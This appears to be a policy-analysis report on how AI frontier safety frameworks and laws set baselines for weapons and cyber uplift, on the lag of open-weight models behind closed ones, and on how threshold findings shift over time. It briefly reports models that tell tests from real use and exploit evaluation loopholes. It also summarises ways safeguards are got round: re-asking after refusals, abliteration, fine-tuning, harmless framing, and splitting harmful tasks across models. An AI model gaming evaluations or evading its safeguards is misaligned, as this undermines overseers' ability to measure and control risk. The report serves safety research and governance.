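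Amazon's biological and cyber thresholds both concern "material uplift" beyond public research or existing tools, with internet search as the only example. A downloadable model is an existing tool, so the baseline could change as new models are released, but the example suggests an older baseline without language models. Amazon used the older baseline in at least one trial of attack plans, reported by Gupta and colleagues, in which the control group had a conventional search engine and no language model. A later team at Amazon could give its control group an open-weight model and still follow the wording, and would probably measure much less uplift.

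Companies may also use other models as a reference when they decide how strong a model's safeguards should be, even if they use a different baseline to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind, for instance, measures danger against a world without generative AI but may adjust its protection of model weights in light of publicly available models.

### How Anthropic changed its upper threshold

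Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The company declared this threshold provisionally crossed for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Nearly a year later, it was still unsure what the threshold's wording required. Anterola and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document that reports that model's test results, in which Anthropic wrote that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes.

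The same card, from April 2026, also discusses the upper threshold, which then covered AI that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, read literally, this wording described Opus 4.7 and "many models already", since they gave significant help to people working on novel chemical and biological weapons. It still placed Opus 4.7 below the threshold, saying that the literal reading did not match the risks its policy was about and that it expected to revise the wording.

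Both positions were possible partly because no baseline was specified. Compared with having only a library, almost any capable chatbot significantly helps a scientist. The word "significantly" was also vague, so a baseline alone would not have settled how much help was too much. With neither the baseline nor the amount of help specified, Anthropic had to decide based on what it had intended.

The new wording took effect on 26 May 2026. Anthropic (2026) described it as a revision "to better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 printed the two versions side by side.

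| | Old upper threshold | New upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Gives significant help | Replaces scarce human expertise |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Extent of the task | Creating or obtaining weapons and deploying them | The whole path from designing a novel agent to deploying it |
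| Comparison | None named | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

To meet the new version of the threshold, the model must let the team do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" fixes the baseline at the best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic's baseline date is two years later than OpenAI's, so any help that the best models of 2023 already gave counts as uplift only under OpenAI's framework. The difference may be small for biology, since RAND's small trial found no significant uplift from 2023 models. But that trial tested planning, not the specialist work that Anthropic's upper threshold covers.

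Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes that its past arguments for why models fell short would also work under the new wording. The new wording may be what the company meant all along, but it is looser in one way and stricter in another. A less severe catastrophe now suffices, but the model has to make the whole task possible. A model that helps a great deal with design and not at all with production could have met the old definition and would fail the new one. Anyone who took the old wording literally would have concluded that many models had crossed the threshold, a conclusion that is much harder to reach under the revision.

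Version 3.4, which followed in July, sets no baseline for the lower threshold. The standard for safeguards also lacks one. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users "will not become significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If this means more likely than with the open-weight models already available, a developer whose model only matches them could meet the standard without safeguards. If it means more likely than without AI, the same developer would need strong safeguards. Anthropic's rules for its periodic Risk Reports support the stricter interpretation. They require the company to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if other developers' models make its own contribution relatively small.

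Anthropic also uses its own earlier models as a reference. Between Risk Reports, it must publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the model does not advance the company's frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. Competitors' releases do not affect this comparison. However, if the earlier analysis underestimated the risk from Mythos Preview, the error would carry over to every model that Anthropic judges to be no more capable.

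Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, it postponed the question in version 2.2 of its policy and dropped it in version 3.0. Version 3.4 does not restore it. They compare two models from April 2026 on the simulated 32-step network attack. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy contained no cyber threshold. Anthropic continued to test cyber capabilities, so the companies differed in what they had promised to do about the results.

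Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which a model would need extra safeguards if it completed this attack even once with a budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). This rule needs no control group or list of rival models, but it must specify the budget, because success rates rise as testers let a model work for longer and have not yet levelled off. Without a specified budget, testers could keep a model under the threshold by choosing a small one, much as they could choose a strong control group if an uplift threshold didn't specify a baseline.

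### Laws in the United States and the European Union

California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. They give the same figures for New York's RAISE Act. Material contribution is a weaker condition than Meta's requirement that a model "uniquely enable" the outcome. If an attacker uses one model to plan and another to solve laboratory problems, both could contribute materially even if neither was indispensable. The phrase does not settle how to treat a model when the attacker could have got the same help from a rival's product.

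Under the California law, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of the kind that underlies chatbots). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website to show that its model adds nothing, but not another company's chatbot or an open-weight model. This exclusion resembles Google's comparison with a world without generative AI.

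The exclusion is narrow because it covers only information. If a model diagnoses a failed experiment from a photograph, no web page contains that help in similar form, even if every fact the model relies on is public. The wording is less clear about text that a model wrote and someone later posted online. The website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, in which case AI output could gradually enter a baseline that was meant to leave AI out.

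SB 53 does not set a capability threshold that every company must use. Anterola and colleagues observe that the law penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum. A company's own baseline can therefore carry legal weight, and an ambiguous one gives a regulator less to enforce.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations in California and the EU, sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities into three tiers, but the first two may overlap. Tier 1 models offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". Tier 2 models give novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021, as in OpenAI's High threshold. The Tier 1 comparison has no date, so it may include the AI answers in today's search results. A model could then fit both tiers if it added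 almost nothing to what people can find today but a great deal to what they could find in 2021.

OpenAI would probably choose the higher tier, since it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. But the framework would be clearer if both tiers used the 2021 baseline. Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition and names no comparison. Only the lowest cyber tier makes a comparison, describing help equivalent to "publicly available resources". The descriptions of the higher two cyber tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds.

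The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under that definition alone, an unchanged model could stop qualifying as the most advanced models improved. But the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than a fixed amount of computing, so progress elsewhere does not automatically release a developer from its duties.

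The Code of Practice uses a moving baseline for protecting weights against theft. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one they could download. But it is hard to decide which model is worse. Beam's rank varied widely between biology tests, so a ranking by general ability could exempt a model that is the best available at something dangerous.

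Under the Code, a developer can do less testing, for example by skipping independent external evaluation, if it shows that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must already be accepted as safe, and availability alone is not enough. This prevents a reckless release from becoming the standard for other developers. The exemption for weights lacks this protection because any downloadable model can serve as the reference, however dangerous it is.

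It is less certain whether a developer in the EU may also excuse a dangerous capability because a competitor's model has it. Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code appears to permit comparisons with open models for security, but that it is unclear whether the Code permits them for other safeguards against misuse.

### International texts

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds at which "severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The phrase fits an absolute threshold slightly better than a marginal one, since it refers to the risk a model poses rather than the risk it adds. But it doesn't specify a baseline, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues report that all the frontier companies adopted the commitments, so OpenAI's comparison with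 2021, Microsoft's comparison with current open-weight models and Anthropic's "significantly help", which has no stated baseline, all developed under the same promise.

In a separate statement, ministers at the Seoul summit recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's High threshold also refers to meaningful assistance, but it specifies a comparison with the tools of 2021, while the ministers' statement specifies no baseline. One government could therefore cite the statement to support restricting a model that novices find far more useful than a search engine, and another could cite it to defend the same model because a free model is just as useful.

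In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, scientists, former politicians and other public figures urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours to prohibit. The call does not specify a baseline for weapons uplift.

Negotiators might start with the companies' lower biological thresholds, which Anterola and colleagues consider easier to harmonise than the upper ones. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all describe substantial help for people with limited expertise or resources who want to make dangerous weapons. Anterola and colleagues warn that the companies agree only in wording, and prefer a threshold based on shared measurements. A treaty that copied the shared wording would leave each signatory to choose its own control group.

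## How quickly openly available models catch up

Microsoft's framework and parts of the EU Code of Practice compare a new model with the best models that anyone can download, so the result depends on how fast open-weight models improve. The usual measure is the *release lag*, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates for 2026 range from three to ten months. The evidence is fairly good for cyberattacks, but no public comparison is good enough to estimate the lag for biological weapons.

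### Matching an open-weight model to an older closed one

To estimate the lag, analysts take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first scored at least as high. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. If Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model above 151.6, the lag is five months.

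The lag for a single model is very uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had passed it more than eight months earlier. If it is at the top, there was no lag, because Kimi K2.6 was about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later. This spread probably overstates the uncertainty in the lag, since some errors in the index would shift every model's score in the same direction.

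Averages over many models are more reliable. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025, and at four months for the period since January 2026. It also reports the gap in index points, 7 in the earlier edition and 8 in the later one, but the two figures are not comparable because o3 and GPT-5 were about 7 points apart in October and are less than 3 points apart in the May table.

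These estimates measure how long open-weight models took to match older closed models, not how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on another combined index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that this matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody could know in June when an open-weight model would reach that score.

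The measured lag also depends on when closed developers release their models. If a company holds a finished model for three months of safety checks, the measured lag is three months shorter, even though open-weight developers are working no faster.

### One model, several lags

GLM-5.2 is a useful test case because several groups evaluated it. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The first row below is Z.ai's own claim, which CAISI quotes.

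| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Three weeks to two months |
| Combined index, as yaroslavvb calculates it | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
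| AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Open-weight models tend to trail closed models by less time on public benchmarks than on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each of a series of scores, usually five points apart. Across about 110 such comparisons, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

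A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to do well on them. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, the model scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The gap may also be wider on PortBench because the test is harder, which leaves more room for scores to differ.

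The private figure could also be too long because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy scores lower than the original. Bad configuration cannot explain the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

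Tests of weapons-related skills provide a third set of estimates. AISI compared two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and concluded that the Chinese models trail by 4 to 7 months. Its 70 short tasks cover skills such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography, and each model had five attempts per task. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

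Both models were further behind on the simulated 32-step network attack. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the skill for one step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, favours a broader explanation in his newsletter Import AI (2026). He thinks open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has an interest in that conclusion, although the PortBench scores are consistent with it.

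Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra safeguards after a single completion. By that rule, an open-weight model had caught up about three months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, although its average progress was still far behind. Kimi K3 was even further behind at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The best models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, full control over what the target runs, on an average of 20 of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

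It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months depending on the task, so open-weight models are probably closer now than they were then. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in 2026. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, also suggests that the gap may be closing on some long tasks. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. The latest cyber estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, is 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, near the top of AISI's 2026 range.

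### Biology

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and the governments' published tests leave a large gap on biology. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber. CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models did, which is evidence of weak safeguards but doesn't show whether the model could guide anyone through an experiment.

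The closest thing to a measurement of the lag in biology comes from comparing two sets of test results. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Reflection AI later gave some of the same tests to 13 open-weight models. On the molecular biology questions, GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% and Kimi K3 scored 59.3%, which suggests that an open-weight model caught up within about three months. But the difference between the scores is not much larger than the sampling error, and the two groups used different settings and numbers of runs.

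Refusals are a worse problem because they make it unclear when a closed model first reached a given level. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, refused more than half of the molecular biology questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If that result counts, Kimi K3 reached GPT-5.5's level about 14 months after a closed model did. But Opus 4 may have answered the easier questions, so neither 3 months nor 14 is a reliable estimate.

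OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 avoided this problem because the versions tested did not refuse requests. The two were about equal on SecureBio's tests less than four months after o3's release. But OpenAI built both models, so the comparison does not show how quickly a competitor would catch up. The lag in biology may also grow. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, predicts that gaps in available data will widen the divide between open and proprietary systems.

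### What a score leaves out

Two models with the same score can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker, partly because one may be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the failures were independent, 71 attempts would succeed at least once about 51% of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a model that gets stuck at one step will often get stuck there again, and defenders of a real network might notice the failed attempts.

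Those prices are for using the developer's own service. An attacker who wants privacy has to run the model on other hardware, which can require a lot of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, so at one byte per parameter its weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best closed models within a year. So the lag is a few months for someone who can rent a cluster of specialised chips, and perhaps a year for someone with a good gaming computer.

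Setting up a very large model also takes skill, as does retraining it to be more dangerous. The need for skill protects against novices only until someone skilled publishes an altered copy that others can download.

The safeguards on recent open-weight models did little to stop testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers got around this by asking again. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. Beam is more cautious, refusing or redirecting 88.9% of harmful requests according to Reflection AI. But users can remove these refusals by retraining the model or by *abliteration*, which suppresses the internal pattern that produces them.

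Closed models have further protections, such as filters on requests and answers, which CAISI switched off when it measured the models' full capability. The published lags therefore compare open-weight models with versions of closed models that the public cannot use. If the public version of a closed model reliably blocks help with exploits, and an open-weight model matches the closed model's underlying skill four months later, most attackers first gain access to that skill through the open-weight release.

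Developers cannot take back a model once they release it openly. Their main remaining control is the licence, which can forbid harmful uses but is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited this.

### How the baseline can fall

Closed models can leave the baseline, but released open-weight models stay in it. Let O(t) be an attacker's chance of success with the best open-weight model released by date t, and C(t) the chance with the best closed model that will actually help them on that date. For an attacker who uses whichever single model is better, the baseline is

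B(t) = max(O(t), C(t))

As long as defences stay the same, O(t) can only rise or stay level. C(t) falls when a developer withdraws a model or improves its safeguards. If the chance is 40% with the closed model and 28% with the open-weight one, blocking the closed model lowers the baseline only to 28%. That reduction lasts until an open-weight model also gives a 40% chance.

Developers of closed models already withhold some of the information their models could provide. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on human pathogens and Opus 4 refused over 90%. But SecureBio's experts found that describing a request as harmless could weaken GPT-5.5's refusals, and the model sometimes said it would not help and then gave much of the answer.

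Open-weight developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. These models did poorly on proxy questions for knowledge of biological threats, while their general abilities were unaffected. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on new material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens.

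That is good durability by the standards of open-weight safeguards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant method so far, and reports that undoing it takes orders of magnitude more compute than undoing safeguards added after training. But 300 million tokens is a small amount for a well-equipped attacker. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 80,000 times as many. The protein study also describes protecting open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

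Filtering also works on specialised biological models. The same study removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. This made the models worse at handling viral proteins, with the biggest decline in the larger models, but they handled other proteins as well as before. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents could make such safeguards easier to undo, because an agent can do technical work that the attacker could not.

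Even filtering that nobody could undo would leave gaps. A model trained without certain papers can still read them if a user finds and supplies them. Filtering also works less well against hacking, since much of what a model needs to write an exploit is ordinary programming knowledge. It cannot lower O(t), because the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded remain available. At most, it can keep new releases from raising O(t), and only if most leading developers filter. Reflection AI's filters for Beam covered personal data and sexual content, and the company plans to add detection for specific harms in future models.

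### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. A capability usually appears first in a closed model. Until an open-weight model matches it, defenders with access to the closed model can use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Repairing weaknesses is one way to reduce O(t) itself, because an attacker with the same model is less likely to succeed against a repaired system.

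In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, defenders would have had until some time between August and November before those models caught up. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps, so the dates are only a rough guide.

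The lag gives defenders less useful time than its length suggests, because they need part of it to find flaws and install fixes. If an open-weight model catches up after five months, and defenders need two months to find and fix a flaw and another four to install the fix everywhere, some systems remain exposed for a month after the model catches up. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, since it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per exploit.

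Open-weight models help defenders too. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks Delangue's argument is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both claims can be true, since a company with its own security engineers can start using a new model immediately, while a hospital may still be waiting to install last month's updates.

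Preparing defenses against a biological attack generally takes longer than updating software, because it involves vaccines, disease surveillance and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A lag of a few months before openly available models catch up would leave time for little of that work.

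## How findings change as the baseline rises

Open-weight models follow closed ones within months, so a finding made under a marginal threshold can reverse between January and June, even if nobody has altered the model. Other developers' releases don't affect absolute thresholds, but findings made under those thresholds also go out of date.

### One unchanged model, two findings

In an invented example, attackers of a certain kind succeed in 1.0% of their attempts without AI. A regulator sets an absolute threshold of 2.5% for the success rate with a model's help. It also sets a marginal threshold of 0.5 percentage points above the success rate with the best open-weight model.

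| Month | Model tested | Success with it | Success with best open-weight model | Lead | Marginal threshold | Absolute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.8 points | Exceeds | Within |
| June | A, unchanged | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 | Within | Within |
| December | B | 2.9% | 2.6% | 0.3 points | Within | Exceeds |

Model A exceeds the marginal threshold in January, but no longer does once an open-weight model reaches 1.5%. By June an open-weight model matches A. A is the same in both months, but attackers are better off in June because a free download now gives them a 2.0% chance instead of 1.2%. This increase in danger is why the finding on A became more favourable.

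The January finding can still be useful, because if the regulator keeps A away from attackers, they have to wait up to five months for the same help. A marginal threshold can therefore delay a given level of danger, but it no longer justifies the restriction once someone else supplies an equivalent model.

Model B gives attackers almost one and a half times the chance of success that Model A did, yet it passes the marginal test that A failed. The open-weight model used as B's baseline is itself over the absolute threshold, at 2.6%. Open-weight developers could have gone from 1.2% to 2.6% without breaching the marginal rule by releasing successive models at 1.6%, 2.0%, 2.3% and 2.6%.

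### A fixed baseline plus a margin

An uplift limit over a fixed baseline is an absolute threshold written in a different way. Let x be the success rate with the new model, b the rate with the tools of some past date, and m the permitted uplift. The rule

x − b ≤ m

is the same as

x ≤ b + m

and since b and m are both constants, so is their sum. If b is 1.0% and m is 1.5 points, the ceiling is 2.5%. With a moving baseline B(t), the ceiling B(t) + m moves too.

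The fixed version leaves out changes that have nothing to do with AI. A volunteer who tests a model today also uses today's laboratory equipment, which the old baseline lacks. If n(t) is the current success rate without AI, the measured difference has two parts:

x(t) − b = [x(t) − n(t)] + [n(t) − b]

The first bracket is what AI adds, and the rest comes from other changes since the baseline date. Suppose cheaper equipment has raised the success rate without AI from 1.0% to 1.5%, and a new model raises it to 2.7%. The success rate now exceeds the 2.5% ceiling, although the model adds only 1.2 points, less than the 1.5 points the rule was meant to allow.

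Defences can have the opposite effect. If better screening of DNA orders halves every success rate, a model that would have given attackers a 3.0% chance gives them 1.5% and passes. That finding holds while the screening works but reverses if the screening lapses, again without any change to the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends building baselines from historical attack rates, which reflect the defences of earlier years.

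The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, considers this a weakness of static standards, because threats also evolve for reasons unrelated to AI. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, addressed this by measuring risk against a baseline "excluding other advanced AI systems", which could change with anything except AI. The company could later relax a model's required protections if defences improved or if dangerous information became more widely available, but it could not count other companies' language models as a source of that information, in order to avoid a race to the bottom.

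The two permitted reasons for relaxing protections are better defences and the spread of dangerous information through other channels. Better defences reduce the number of successful attacks, but the spread of information lowers a model's uplift only because attackers can do more without the model. This is the same perverse result as in the June finding on A.

Anthropic explicitly excluded other AI models from the baseline, but some other wording is vaguer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm "beyond what conventional tools already enable". That phrase, like Amazon's reference to existing tools, may eventually cover chatbots.

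### What steady progress does to a marginal threshold

Suppose the best closed model improves by g points a month and open-weight models match it after a lag of L months. If the closed frontier starts at a, then

F(t) = a + g × t

O(t) = F(t − L) = a + g × (t − L)

F(t) − O(t) = g × L

The best closed model's lead depends on how fast models improve and how long the lag is, not on how dangerous they have become. If models improve by 0.1 points a month and the lag is six months, the lead is always 0.6 points.

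| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.6 points |
| 12 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.6 points |
| 24 | 4.4% | 3.8% | 0.6 points |
| 36 | 5.6% | 5.0% | 0.6 points |

Every frontier model in this table exceeds a marginal threshold of 0.5 points. If the lag were four months, the lead would be 0.4 points and none of them would exceed the threshold, from month 0 through month 36. Most estimates of the real lag in 2026 run from three to ten months, which at this rate of growth means a lead of 0.3 to 1.0 points. Whether the threshold covers all frontier models or none would therefore depend on the length of the lag, which analysts have not settled. By contrast, the closed frontier crosses the absolute threshold of 2.5% in month 5, and every later frontier model exceeds it. Open-weight models cross it in month 11.

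Even when the marginal threshold catches every model, it may not hold them back for long. A model comes within the limit once open-weight models are within m points of it, which takes

w = L − m / g

months. With a lag of six months, a limit of 0.5 points and growth of 0.1 points a month, w is one month. A regulator who held back each new frontier model until it passed the marginal test would delay each one by about four weeks.

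Comparing an open-weight release with the best closed models makes the rule even looser. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive pre-release testing for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones. If open-weight models always trail by six months, none of them ever gets that testing, no matter how capable they become.

Analysts could also include models they expect to be released in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. If capabilities grow steadily, an open-weight model will match today's frontier model in L months. Every frontier model would therefore have no lead over a baseline that looks L months ahead, and would pass.

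If the frontier doubled every year and open-weight models stayed six months behind, the best closed model would always be about 1.4 times as good as the best open-weight one. Its lead in points would grow with the level, from 0.44 points when the frontier stood at 1.5% to about 1.5 points when it stood at 5%. Every frontier model above roughly 1.7% would therefore exceed a limit of 0.5 points on the lead, but none would exceed a limit set as a ratio of, say, 1.5 times the best open-weight model. Real progress is less regular than in this example.

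Progress may also slow as models approach the limit of what advice can do for an attacker. If the frontier gained 0.02 points a month and open-weight models trailed by six months, the lead would be only 0.12 points, so marginal findings would look most reassuring when models were most dangerous. Marginal thresholds are better at detecting sudden jumps, such as the one AISI measured in hacking ability in April 2026. If one release took the frontier from 2.0% to 4.0% while open-weight models were still at 1.4%, the lead of 2.6 points would be easy to detect.

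### Why absolute findings expire too

People can learn to do more with a model even when its weights stay the same. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, call such improvements "non-model gains" and describe three kinds.

Inference gains come from letting a model use more computation on each question. One such technique raised a small open-weight model, with about four billion parameters, to the level of OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini. Systems gains come from software that gives a model tools or coordinates several copies of it. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Asset gains come from resources that the original testers did not have, such as classified data or specialised hardware, so they mostly concern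 governments.

A model that passes an absolute test can fail it later for any of these reasons. In the invented example, suppose new software raises the success rate with Model A from 2.0% to 2.6%, putting A above the absolute threshold. Its marginal finding may not change, because the same software might raise the success rate with the best open-weight model from 2.0% to 2.5%. According to Goemans and colleagues, systems gains spread easily because anyone can copy the method once it is known.

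Developers try to anticipate these gains when they elicit a model's abilities, but they cannot try everything that outsiders will try. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers estimate what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of the most it could ever do. This estimate is easier to make but still needs a date, because the same budget tends to buy more computation each year. Goemans and colleagues also accept that the underlying model may remain the main constraint, in which case old findings would go out of date more slowly.

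Some findings are wrong from the start, but the error is discovered only later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that evaluation scores can be misleading because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. It tells developers to test again after a material change in a model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. The list does not include the release of another developer's model, although that can change what an existing model makes possible.

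In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired strong closed models, which refuse harmful requests, with weaker open-weight models, which usually comply but lack skill. They did not need to jailbreak the strong model because they used it only for the parts of a task that were difficult but looked innocent, and left the easy but harmful parts to the weak model.

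On a test of writing code with deliberate security flaws, Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama 2 70B succeeded in 43% of cases together, but in no more than about 3% alone. The gain was smaller when Opus was paired with Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, which succeeded about 24% of the time alone and about 50% with Opus. Success generally rose with the ability of either model, so Jones and colleagues expect the risk from combining models to grow as models improve.

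These results come from early-2024 models, another AI model graded the answers, and the tasks did not include biological weapons. They show that the effect exists, but not how large it would be for a serious attack. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should keep testing combinations as long as a model is in use.

A better open-weight model can therefore change findings about an older model in either direction. In June, Model A and the best open-weight model each give attackers a 2.0% chance of success. Suppose their strengths differ and an attacker with both has a 2.8% chance. A's lead is zero, but its contribution is 0.8 percentage points, which exceeds the marginal threshold. The 2.8% chance also exceeds the absolute threshold.

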